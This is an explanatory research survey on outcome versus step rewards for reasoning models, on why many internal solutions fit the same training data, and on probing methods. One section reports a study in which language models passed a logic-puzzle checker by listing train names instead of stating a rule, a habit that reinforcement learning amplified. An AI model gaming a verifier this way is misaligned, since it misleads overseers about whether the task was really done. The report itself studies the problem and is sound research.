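*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives a more pessimistic answer for processes in which later steps blur the effects of earlier ones. Suppose a solution is either on track or off track, each step switches between the two with probability 5%, and the answer is right if the solution ends on track. A solution that is on track now has a 95% chance of being on track one step later, compared with 5% for one that is off track. This gap of 90 percentage points shrinks by a tenth with each further step. After 20 steps the chances are 56% and 44%, and after 50 they are 50.3%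 and 49.7%.

In general, let k be the number of steps between the step in question and the outcome, and let Δ² measure how strongly good and bad versions of the step differ at first. The contraction coefficient η is an upper limit on the share of this difference that survives each later step. In the example, it is 0.9², or 0.81. A test whose two error rates add up to at most ε then needs at least

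n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^k · Δ²)

outcomes, as long as η^k · Δ² is at most 1. Turning the formula around gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance at which n outcomes can still be enough. It is roughly ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η). With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, it is about 110 steps for η = 0.9 but only 32 for η = 0.7. For η = 0.9, doubling the data adds fewer than seven steps.

Emadi attributes the contrast with Jia and colleagues to coverage. Jia and colleagues assume that C stays bounded, while Emadi argues that in long chains of reasoning it grows exponentially with the number of steps. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because in the on-track example both states remain common at every step and C stays small.

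Emadi's bound applies to tests that use only final outcomes, whereas the method of Jia and colleagues also uses the intermediate steps. In the example, a learner that can recognize the two states could count how often each leads to the other, then work backwards from the answer. A few dozen solutions would be enough to tell which early state is better. With Δ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, a test based only on outcomes 50 steps later would need about 30,000.

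The goals also differ, since Jia and colleagues want a policy that earns a high reward and Emadi wants to judge a particular step. In the example, being off track 50 steps before the end lowers the chance of a correct answer by only half a percentage point, so a model can earn nearly the highest reward without learning to stay on track at that step.

Jia and colleagues also add rewards, while Emadi's model of sequential reasoning multiplies them, so a single faulty step makes the whole solution invalid. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being sound, an average solution has 99 sound steps, but only 37% of solutions are valid. Under this rule, a solution with a faulty first step always fails, and one with a sound first step succeeds 37% of the time. A few dozen outcomes would be enough to detect this difference. The signal from a single step therefore fades severely only if later steps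 can repair errors or if errors are so common that almost every solution fails.

It is still unclear how quickly the signal fades in real reasoning. Emadi confirmed the predicted decay on artificial chains with ten states, but used a language model mainly to test other predictions, including that extra completions of the same problem soon stop adding information because their outcomes are correlated. Estimating η from data remains future work.

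### Human labels for every step

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the best-known experiment on step labels, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of reward model to score solutions. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is right, and a process reward model predicts whether each step is correct. Both started from GPT-4, and a fixed version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions.

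People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems, stopping at the first wrong step in each solution. The process reward model scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities it assigned to each step being correct, so a low probability for any one step gave the whole solution a low score.

In the test, each reward model picked one of many solutions to each problem. The process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, while the outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, the figures were 72.9% for the process reward model, 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the most common answer.

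The training sets weren't comparable. The outcome reward model learned from about ten times as many solutions, and the step labels came mostly from wrong solutions that had looked convincing to an earlier model. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, in which the large process reward model took the place of the human labellers. Three series of models saw the same solutions with different labels:

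- step labels up to the first error, which worked best;
- a verdict from the large model on each whole solution, which came second;
- an automatic check of the final answer, which came last.

The answer check accepts right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and the gap between it and the large model's verdict reflects this. The gap between the verdict and the step labels shows how much it helps to know where the first error is.

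An earlier comparison on grade-school problems had found similar results for outcome and step labels. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of step labels in that comparison. They measured how well reward models choose solutions, but didn't test whether the outcome reward model could locate errors. That model made a prediction at every token (a word or part of a word), but in training each token received the label of the whole solution.

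### Step scores from outcome labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, found a way to get step scores from a reward model trained only on outcomes. They define the reward for a solution y as

r(y) = β · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the solution, π_ref(y) is the probability from a frozen reference model, and β is a constant. Training raises r for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm turns r into a sum with one term per token. Adding the terms within a step gives that step's score. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit process reward model.

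This definition selects one of the many ways to divide a total score among steps. Suppose the reference model completes a partial solution in two equally likely ways, and the ratio π/π_ref is 3 for the first finished solution and 1 for the second. The ratio for the partial solution must be their average, 2, because π's probabilities for the completions add up to 1. With β = 1, the running score for the partial solution is ln 2, or 0.69. The last step adds 0.41 in the first solution and −0.69 in the second.

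The same relation holds for any two language models that give every text a nonzero probability, even untrained ones. It guarantees that the step scores fit the model's own rewards for finished solutions, but those rewards may be wrong. Even if they are right, a low score means that a step makes well-rewarded endings less likely, not necessarily that the step is faulty.

Yuan and colleagues trained their models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, and used the lowest step score to choose among new solutions. With less than 1/38 of the training data, their method beat a version of Math-Shepherd, which gets its step labels from repeated completions. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't improve the results further. Those labels also come from final answers, so the result doesn't show that human step labels would be useless.

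Success in choosing good solutions is also weak evidence that the scores identify the faulty steps. In the equation example, the lowest score is −1 under both scorings, so using either one would lead to the same choice of solutions, even though they give the low score to different steps.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes several other ways to produce step scores from coarse labels. FreePRM, for example, derives provisional step labels from whether the final answer was right. Calling a model a "process reward model" also guarantees little about it, since even an outcome reward model is a trivial example under the definition in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025).

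### Judging steps after training on answers

Training on final answers may also teach a model to judge steps when asked. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, tested this on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which the first error, if any, is known. The model has to name the first faulty step or say that there is none. The F1 score combines its accuracy on faulty and correct solutions.

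| Model | Main training signal | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | example answers to instructions | 49.3 |
| QwQ-32B | rewards for final answers | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | rewards for final answers | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | step labels | 78.3 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | step labels from repeated completions | 31.5 |

The two reasoning models beat every model in the comparison trained on step labels. However, they could reason at length before giving a verdict, while the process reward models scored the steps directly. DeepSeek-R1's training also included supervised examples, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards.

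Feng and colleagues avoided some of these problems with a controlled experiment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter base model with rewards for final answers, and its ProcessBench score rose along with its accuracy. On the two easier problem sets, most of the gain in judging steps came within the first 80 training steps. Some of this early gain may come from learning to follow the instructions and answer in the required form. Training may also have brought out an ability that the base model already had.

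The models judged solutions better when they could solve the problem themselves. QwQ-32B correctly judged 83% of the solutions to problems it could solve and 72% of the others. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 73% and 31%. The models may therefore judge partly by solving the problem again and comparing the results. When Feng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B its own solution as a reference, its F1 rose from 45.1 to 63.9. Doing the same for QwQ-32B made no difference, perhaps because it already works out a solution while judging.

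Both reasoning models did much worse when they judged their own solutions to difficult competition problems, with 64 solutions per problem. On the 12 problems that Feng and colleagues list for QwQ-32B, the model accepted 174 solutions, of which only six (3.4%) were correct. Accepting solutions at random would have given 2.3%. On the 14 problems listed for DeepSeek-R1, 18% of the solutions it accepted were correct, compared with 12% for random acceptance. These tests concern whole solutions, but a model that can't tell whether its solution contains an error is unlikely to find the error without help.

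*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) separately tests whether a model can locate an error. The model is told that its answer is wrong and asked for the step where the error originated, so it receives the bag label and has to find the instance. In a harder version, the model has only its own judgment that the answer is probably wrong, and it may reply that no step is faulty.

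*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a very similar prompt. On programming problems, it measures the distance between the step the model picks and the step a stronger model picks. This avoids the cost of human labels, but the two models could agree and still be wrong, for example by both picking the step where the error becomes visible instead of the one that caused it.

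### Different processes with the same reward

When a program checks the answers, the objective is the probability that the program accepts an output (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026). A model with 90% correct outputs therefore scores no higher than one with 10% correct and 80% wrong outputs if the program accepts all of these and rejects the rest.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues measured such a case with logic puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026). Each puzzle describes several trains and states which ones go east. The task is to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A simple checker tests whether the output gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle. A list of the eastbound trains by name passes this test, even though it contains no rule.

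To tell the two apart, the researchers renamed the trains and cars but left their properties unchanged. A real rule still works after the renaming, while a list of the old names fails. They gave each model 1,000 puzzles and counted the outputs that passed only before the renaming:

| Model | Outputs that passed only before renaming |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
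| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 |

On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a real rule in 3% of cases and passed with a shortcut in 74%, so the simple checker would have scored it at about 77%. Some shortcuts were plain lists of names, while others had the names inside something that looked like a rule.

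Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models without this kind of reinforcement learning. This comparison can't establish the cause, because OpenAI's training methods are only presumed, and some models with such training, including Olmo 3 32B, also took no shortcuts. The researchers got better evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and varied only the checker. With the simple checker, the scores before and after renaming rose together for about 250 training steps and then separated. After 500 steps, the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With a checker that renamed the objects, the gap stayed near zero.

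Renaming objects, like the photo of empty rails, provides a case in which the two solutions receive different labels. It helps here because the shortcut is visible in the output. If an invalid argument leads to a correct number, renaming may not reveal the problem, and someone has to check the steps.

Researchers disagree about how much training amplifies such errors. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts two accounts. In one, training still works when the checker is wrong up to 20% of the time, and any gaming comes from the base model. In the other, training amplifies even a trace of gaming. The accounts may differ partly because they involve different kinds of error. A checker's random mistakes don't consistently favour any way of solving a problem, but a checker that accepts every correct list rewards listing each time.

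## What selects one internal solution among many that fit

If a checker accepts a list of train names as readily as a real rule, the reward can't determine which of the two a model learns. That depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever else makes training more likely to reach one solution than another. Sources of this bias include the pooling rule, the size of the starting weights, penalties on large weights and random noise during training. For very simple networks, researchers can describe every solution that fits and then work out which of these influences narrows the set.

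### Changes that the next layer undoes

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies two-layer linear networks. The first layer turns an input x into hidden activity h = W₁x, and the second turns h into the output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output the same for every input, because the second layer undoes the change to h.

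Suppose a network with two hidden units has to copy its input, which is (1, 0) for a photo of a train and (0, 1) for a photo of a duck. Network A does this in the simplest way. We get Network B by applying the matrix Q, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.1), to Network A.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights (rows) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1), (0, 0.1) |
| Second-layer weights (rows) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, −10), (0, 10) |
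| Hidden activity for the train | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hidden activity for the duck | (0, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Cosine similarity of the two | 0 | 0.995 |
| Output for the duck | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Sum of all squared weights | 4 | 203 |

Networks A and B behave identically, but someone who looked only at the hidden units would conclude that A separates trains from ducks and B hardly does. B's second layer magnifies the small difference left by its first layer.

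### Four classes of solution

A similarity matrix is a common way to summarize a hidden layer. It records how similar the layer's responses are for every pair of inputs. Braun and colleagues examined which similarity matrices are possible across all solutions with the lowest possible training error. They distinguished four classes of solution by what else a solution minimizes. "Size" in the table means a sum of squares.

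| Class | What it also minimizes | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost any |
| Least-squares | size of the combined map W₂W₁ | almost any |
| Minimum representation norm | size of the hidden activity plus size of W₂ | one, fixed by the data |
| Minimum weight norm | size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | one, fixed by the data |

The hidden layer can take almost any structure, as long as it keeps the information that the output needs. To show how much freedom this leaves, the researchers trained a network on a task that places items in a hierarchy, and found a solution whose hidden activity, plotted as points, forms the shape of an elephant.

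In both norm-minimizing classes, the data determine how similar the hidden activity is for any two items. With minimum representation norm, items close together in the hierarchy had similar hidden activity. With minimum weight norm, this similarity also depended on how similar the inputs were. Neither class determines how a single unit responds. For example, rotating network A's hidden activity by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) for the train and (−0.71, 0.71) for the duck. Every unit now responds differently, but the similarity between the two patterns is still 0 and the squared weights still add up to 4.

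This freedom affects the usual tools for comparing networks. In simulations, Braun and colleagues moved randomly through the solutions in each class. How well one network's hidden activity predicted another's depended more on their solution classes than on whether they computed the same function. A linear decoder fitted at the start soon failed as the hidden activity changed, although the network's outputs stayed the same. So if a probe stops working during training, the model may still have the information in another form.

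### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Better generalization can't be the reason training selects orderly representations in these linear networks, because the error on new data depends only on the combined map W₂W₁. Networks A and B have the same combined map, so they make the same errors on every test set.

Noise in the inputs doesn't distinguish between these solutions either, since it affects the output only through the combined map. Robustness to this noise favours the least-squares class, which leaves the hidden layer almost unconstrained.

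Noise in the weights does make a difference. If every weight in the example receives independent noise with variance s², the expected squared error in the output, averaged over the two photos, is approximately

s² · (size of the hidden activity + size of W₂).

That is 4s² for network A and 203s² for network B, so B's error is about 50 times larger. B's second layer multiplies any disturbance of the second hidden unit by 10. Solutions in the minimum-representation-norm class minimize the quantity in brackets. Braun and colleagues prove that, with suitably scaled noise, only solutions in this class are the most robust to noise in the weights.

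The proof shows which solutions are most robust, but not that training finds them. Penalties on large weights encourage similar solutions, and Braun and colleagues cite evidence that gradient descent itself can favour solutions with small weights.

They found the same freedom in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. After ordinary training from small starting weights, its hidden activity was similar for images of the same digit. The researchers then altered the weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. The classification task therefore allowed a solution that ordinary training had not produced.

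### Spare units in nonlinear networks

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) worked out where this freedom comes from in networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. The function-preserving changes they considered can only add, duplicate or rescale hidden features. For example, a ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. However, the unit then contributes 100 times as much to the similarity matrix. Adding a unit with an outgoing weight of zero also changes the similarities without affecting the output.

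Wider networks have more of this freedom. For P images with at least P − 1 pixels each, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 spare units are generally enough to bring the similarity matrix arbitrarily close to perfect correlation or anticorrelation with any other matrix. That is 44 spare units for 10 images and 4,949 for 100.

A network of any width must keep at least one unit for each feature its function needs, so spare units can outweigh the necessary ones but not replace them. A preference for small weights can also remove the freedom to vary the internal structure. A unit with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1 adds 2 to the sum of squared weights. Rescaling those weights to 10 and 0.1 keeps their product the same but raises the unit's contribution to 100.01. Under certain conditions, minimizing this sum leaves a single similarity matrix at every width, in which each feature counts according to its contribution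 to the output.

### When a hard task fixes single units

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They try to explain why neural networks trained on demanding tasks often resemble one another and the brain. They start from the contravariance principle, an earlier philosophical proposal that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike.

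Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map (plus a constant) turns one network's activity into the other's. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one network matches a single unit in the other, apart from a constant factor. Weak alignment usually allows rotations, which mix the units, but the theorem shows that a nonlinear step can rule these out.

Suppose two ReLU units in one network receive a and b as inputs, and two units in another receive a + b and a − b. Before the ReLU, each pair is a linear function of the other. After it, the first pair's outputs bend where a = 0 or b = 0, and the second pair's bend where a + b = 0 or a − b = 0. A linear map can't move a bend, so if the next layer uses these outputs, the two networks' activations are no longer linearly related at that layer. Two networks that are weakly aligned at both layers must therefore have their bends in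 the same places, which means their units match.

The argument applies only to units that are used. A ReLU unit is used if its input is positive for some of the task's data and negative for others, and if the next layer reads its output. Let m be the smallest number of used units with which a network of this design can solve the task to a given accuracy, and d the number of units in the layer. Then

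share of units with a match in the other network ≥ m/d.

In a layer of 1,000 units, the theorem guarantees a match for 80% of the units if the task requires 800, but for only 5% if it requires 50.

A second theorem needs weak alignment only at the last layer being compared. If the networks are minimal, which roughly means that no unit duplicates what others do, alignment spreads backwards through the earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. It can fail for some settings of the weights, but these have probability zero if the weights are drawn from a smooth distribution.

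### Do large trained models meet the assumptions?

The first assumption is that linear agreement already exists. Yamins and Nayebi cite measurements on image classifiers of the same design trained from different random starts. The networks were close to linear agreement just before each nonlinear step but much further from it just after. The theorems have approximate versions that allow for imperfect agreement, but the remaining disagreement lowers the guaranteed share of matches. In the backward version, errors can multiply from layer to layer. If each layer can double an error, ten layers can enlarge it about 1,000 times, and the bound depends on the square of the enlarged error. The researchers haven't yet calculated these factors for real architectures, so the strength of the guarantee for a particular model is unknown.

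No one has measured m/d for a large model either. Yamins and Nayebi expect it to be moderate or high, because larger language models trained on more data keep reaching lower losses, which suggests that the added capacity is useful. But the lower losses could come from more layers or more data, and many units within a layer could still be redundant. Yamins and Nayebi suggest measuring the ratio by removing units or retraining narrower networks.

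Minimality is the hardest assumption to defend, because networks usually start training with far more units than the simplest solution needs. The probability-zero argument is also uncertain, since training doesn't pick weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptional cases, but they leave the question open.

The theorems have a further limit for transformers, where every layer adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream. Linear agreement can spread through this stream, but the theorems don't guarantee that the stream's individual coordinates match. They predict matching units only inside the layers that feed into it.

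Coarse labels often make tasks easy in this sense. One unit can label the four train photos from the start of the report, so in a layer of 100 units the guaranteed share is 1%. Even a perfect match would not show what the unit detects, because the theorem compares units only on the task's own data. A unit that outputs a photo's train score and a unit that outputs its rail score have the same values on all four photos, so they count as aligned, but they would differ on a photo of empty rails.

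### Where the two results agree

The theorems are compatible. Braun and colleagues prove their results for linear networks, where nothing distinguishes individual units, while Yamins and Nayebi rely on the bends that nonlinear steps create. The digit classifier with the elephants was nonlinear, but it had 1,024 hidden units for an easy task, so m/d was probably low.

According to Theiss and colleagues, a hard task can determine which features a network must contain, but not how many copies of them it has, how strong they are, or which extra features it includes. Yamins and Nayebi accept this account and divide the similarity matrix into a core that the task determines and a remainder that it doesn't. The remainder can make up most of the matrix, so two networks with matching units may have very different similarity matrices.

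They still disagree about real models. Theiss and colleagues note that developers usually build larger models for harder tasks. If the number of spare units grows with the difficulty, the set of solutions needn't shrink. Some additional preference, such as one for small weights, would then have to explain why trained networks resemble one another.

### Simplicity and the amount of data

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe another possible preference, for simpler solutions. They draw on singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning, where every setting of the weights has a probability that the data gradually update. For a group of similar solutions with average loss L, the negative logarithm of this probability is, up to a shared constant and smaller terms,

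nL + λ ln n,

where n is the number of examples and λ measures complexity. A lower total means a more probable group. Simple solutions have a low λ and occupy broad regions, in which many different weights give almost the same loss.

If two solutions have the same loss, the simpler one is more probable, and the ratio between their probabilities grows with the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, a solution whose λ is lower by 1 is 1,000 times as probable. The simpler solution can also be more probable when its loss is higher. For example, if one photo in 1,000 in a collection shows empty rails, the rail scorer's average loss is about 0.0022 higher than the train scorer's. If the rail scorer's λ is lower by 1, it is still more probable under the formula in collections of up to about 3,700 photos. In larger collections, the train scorer is more probable.

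Ordinary training doesn't sample from these probabilities, so the formula is at best a guide to which solution training will find. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report that the theory has been useful in studying how structure develops in real networks. The simplest solution also need not be the one the labels were meant to teach. For example, a preference for simplicity helps a network learn to detect trains only if trains are simpler to recognize than rails.

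### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. If that is right, something greatly narrows the range of solutions in practice.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two faults in the evidence for the hypothesis. Common similarity scores rise with the number of features, even for unrelated representations. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

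To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled which image belonged to which text and recomputed the final score. The threshold τ is a value that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a raw score s with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

For example, a pair of small models might score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a pair of large ones 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. Both pairs have a corrected score of 0.2, so the apparent convergence disappears.

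They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. The table shows the correlation between each similarity measure and the language models' performance.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | overall pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | overall shape after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
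| Mutual nearest neighbours | which ten items are closest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, a claim they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They find little evidence for the stronger claim that models converge on the overall geometry. Even among close neighbours, the distances differed between models.

Two later papers question how much the contrast shows. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for taking the maximum over layers can by itself remove a trend in the overall measures, so whether the whole geometry converges remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in more than scale. Some compare the identities of neighbours and others compare distances, so the results don't isolate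 a difference between local and global structure.

The agreement on neighbours seems to be real, but it is weaker than the linear agreement that Yamins and Nayebi assume. Their theorems also concern networks trained on the same task, and these models were not. And agreement between models isn't evidence that they represent what people want them to. If trains nearly always appear with rails, two models could treat the same photos as neighbours because of the rails.

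### The same image from two different networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that standard training often produces poor internal structure behind correct outputs. They compared networks that each generate a single image by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. This let them draw every hidden unit's response as a picture.

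One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the parents of each new generation. Random mutations changed the weights of the networks that produced the images and gradually added units. Users had no fixed target, and one line of descent led to a nearly symmetrical skull. The researchers converted this network into a layered form, gave a copy random weights, and trained that copy by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

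The two networks' outputs looked identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units showed irregular patchworks, and the two halves matched only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas such changes in the trained network distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure fractured, because it computes one regularity in several separate pieces, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others.

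Analyses that don't depend on the choice of units still showed disorder in the trained network. These analyses tested whether the network might have an orderly structure that is visible only in combinations of units, as the rotated version of network A does.

The experiment can't establish that gradient descent is the cause. The bred network grew from small ancestors, and its design evolved together with its weights, while the trained one started at full size with random weights and a single target. Breeding may also have selected for robustness to changes in the weights, because users saw only the mutated offspring and kept those that still looked like something. That would fit Braun and colleagues' results on noise in the weights, but neither group tested this explanation.

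The evidence from large models is much weaker. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but every time gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This could be due to separate counting mechanisms or to one unreliable mechanism. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such signs become harder to find in newer models, but argue that the fractured structure could still be there.

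### Equally accurate models with different explanations

In statistics, the Rashomon effect occurs when many models fit the same data about equally well but suggest different explanations. It is closely related to underspecification as D'Amour and colleagues define it.

Chak and Anderson (2026), in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, looked for such models on purpose in METABRIC, a data set of gene activity in breast tumours. They trained ten models in the usual way and ranked the genes by the size of their weights in the first layer. They then trained three more, one after another, with a penalty for giving high ranks to genes that earlier models in the series had ranked highly.

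| | Ten ordinary models | Three models pushed apart |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 77.5% to 83.6% | 78.2% to 82.2% |
| Different genes in the top-25 lists | 65 | 75 |
| Genes on every list | 9 | 0 |

The three lists of 25 genes contained 75 different genes, so no gene appeared on more than one list. A biologist who trained only one of these models could have drawn conclusions about genes that another, similarly accurate model hardly used.

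Nine genes appeared in the lists from all ten ordinary models, even though completely different lists could also fit the data. This suggests that training favors some solutions over others that fit, so repeating it with new random seeds can greatly understate how many explanations are possible. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that a particular gene is needed to fit the data.

The study is small, and the third new model did far worse on a part of the objective that rewards using few genes, so it isn't really an equally good solution. By the paper's own count, 26 of the 75 genes on the new lists were also on at least one ordinary model's list, so the conclusion that the new and ordinary lists shared nothing is wrong. The size of a first-layer weight is also an uncertain measure of a gene's importance, because rescaling a hidden unit in a ReLU network can change the ranking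 of the genes without changing any prediction.

### Agreement near the point of memorization

The amount and quality of the data also affect how similar two networks become. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on separate samples from the same noisy source. They measured how well an item's nearest neighbour in one network predicted its neighbours in the other.

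For a two-layer linear network with one output, they derived a formula for the correlation between what the two networks learn. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input features, and SNR the ratio of signal to noise. Then

correlation = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α is above 1,

correlation = α · SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α is below 1.

| α | SNR = 1 | SNR = 5 |
|---|---|---|
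| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Agreement vanishes at α = 1, the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly. An exact fit includes the noise, which differs between the two samples. With fewer examples, many solutions fit, and training can find one that distorts the signal less. The noise averages out when there are more examples.

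Agreement dipped similarly in ReLU networks, though some remained at the lowest point. It also dipped in convolutional networks that classified small photos, and replacing some of their labels with random ones reduced it further. High agreement didn't always go with high accuracy. With plenty of data, networks trained at different signal-to-noise ratios had the same test error but different levels of agreement between their representations.

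These differences arise partly because the networks saw different data. In the linear case, the hidden layer contains only the one direction that the output uses, so low agreement means the two networks compute different functions. The dip therefore shows how noise changes what networks learn, not how many internal solutions fit a single data set. It can still mislead studies of convergence, because one group of models may agree more than another simply from having cleaner data.

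### Choosing a solution on purpose

Developers can influence the choice directly instead of leaving it to the side effects of training. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues added a loss that preserves the pattern of similarities between image patches. In work from the company Guide Labs, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) went further and built constraints on internal structure into the training of a language model with 8 billion parameters.

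Steerling-8B has an extra module just before its output that represents the text through a library of over 33,000 concepts with human-readable names. The score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder, so amplifying or suppressing a concept directly changes the output. A probe, by contrast, can succeed by detecting information that the model never uses.

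Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module across a thousandfold range of computing power to measure its effect on performance. The module caused a small loss that didn't grow with scale, and larger models predicted the concepts more accurately. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Many internal solutions thus appear to perform about equally well, and a developer can select a more readable one with a modest loss in performance.

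Selecting one solution required information that next-word prediction doesn't provide. To supply it, the researchers first built a system that labelled passages of text with concepts, and applied it to over a trillion tokens. The constraint doesn't determine the structure of the remainder, which has no named concepts but still contributes to each prediction.

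## Detecting abilities that nobody trained or tested for

The developers of Steerling-8B decided in advance how part of its internal activity should be organized. With most models, researchers have to find out afterwards what training produced, including abilities that no label or reward specified. Their methods range from reading numbers that a model already computes to retraining or disrupting the model. Each method can give false positives and false negatives.

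### Readouts with nothing fitted

The simplest method takes something the model already computes, such as its attention weights, a class activation map or the response of one unit, and compares it with a known answer. If a classifier's map follows the outlines of birds, the match can't come from training a readout on labeled outlines, because no readout was trained. The match shows that the information is easy to read out, but not that the model's output depends on it.

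A researcher still has to choose the layer, the attention head and the threshold, and that choice can act like fitting. If a model has 1,000 attention heads and each has a 1% chance of passing a test by luck, about ten will pass, and a researcher who reports only the best one will seem to have found an ability. Choosing the head on one set of images and testing it on another avoids this error.

A map can also match for reasons unrelated to training, so a blob at the image centre is a useful baseline. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) cites earlier sanity checks in which some heatmap methods were insensitive to a model's parameters or labels. Such a method could produce a plausible map even for an untrained network.

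A failed readout is weak evidence that a network lacks the information, which may be there in another form. For example, CAM located far fewer birds than a feature-based readout did on the same type of network.

### Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's features and learns the weights from labelled examples. The labels create a new problem, since the probe may learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from features that preserve the input completely.

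"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the language model ELMo. Its control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag and uses that tag wherever the word occurs. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

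| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is a common way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably improve selectivity.

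Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word.

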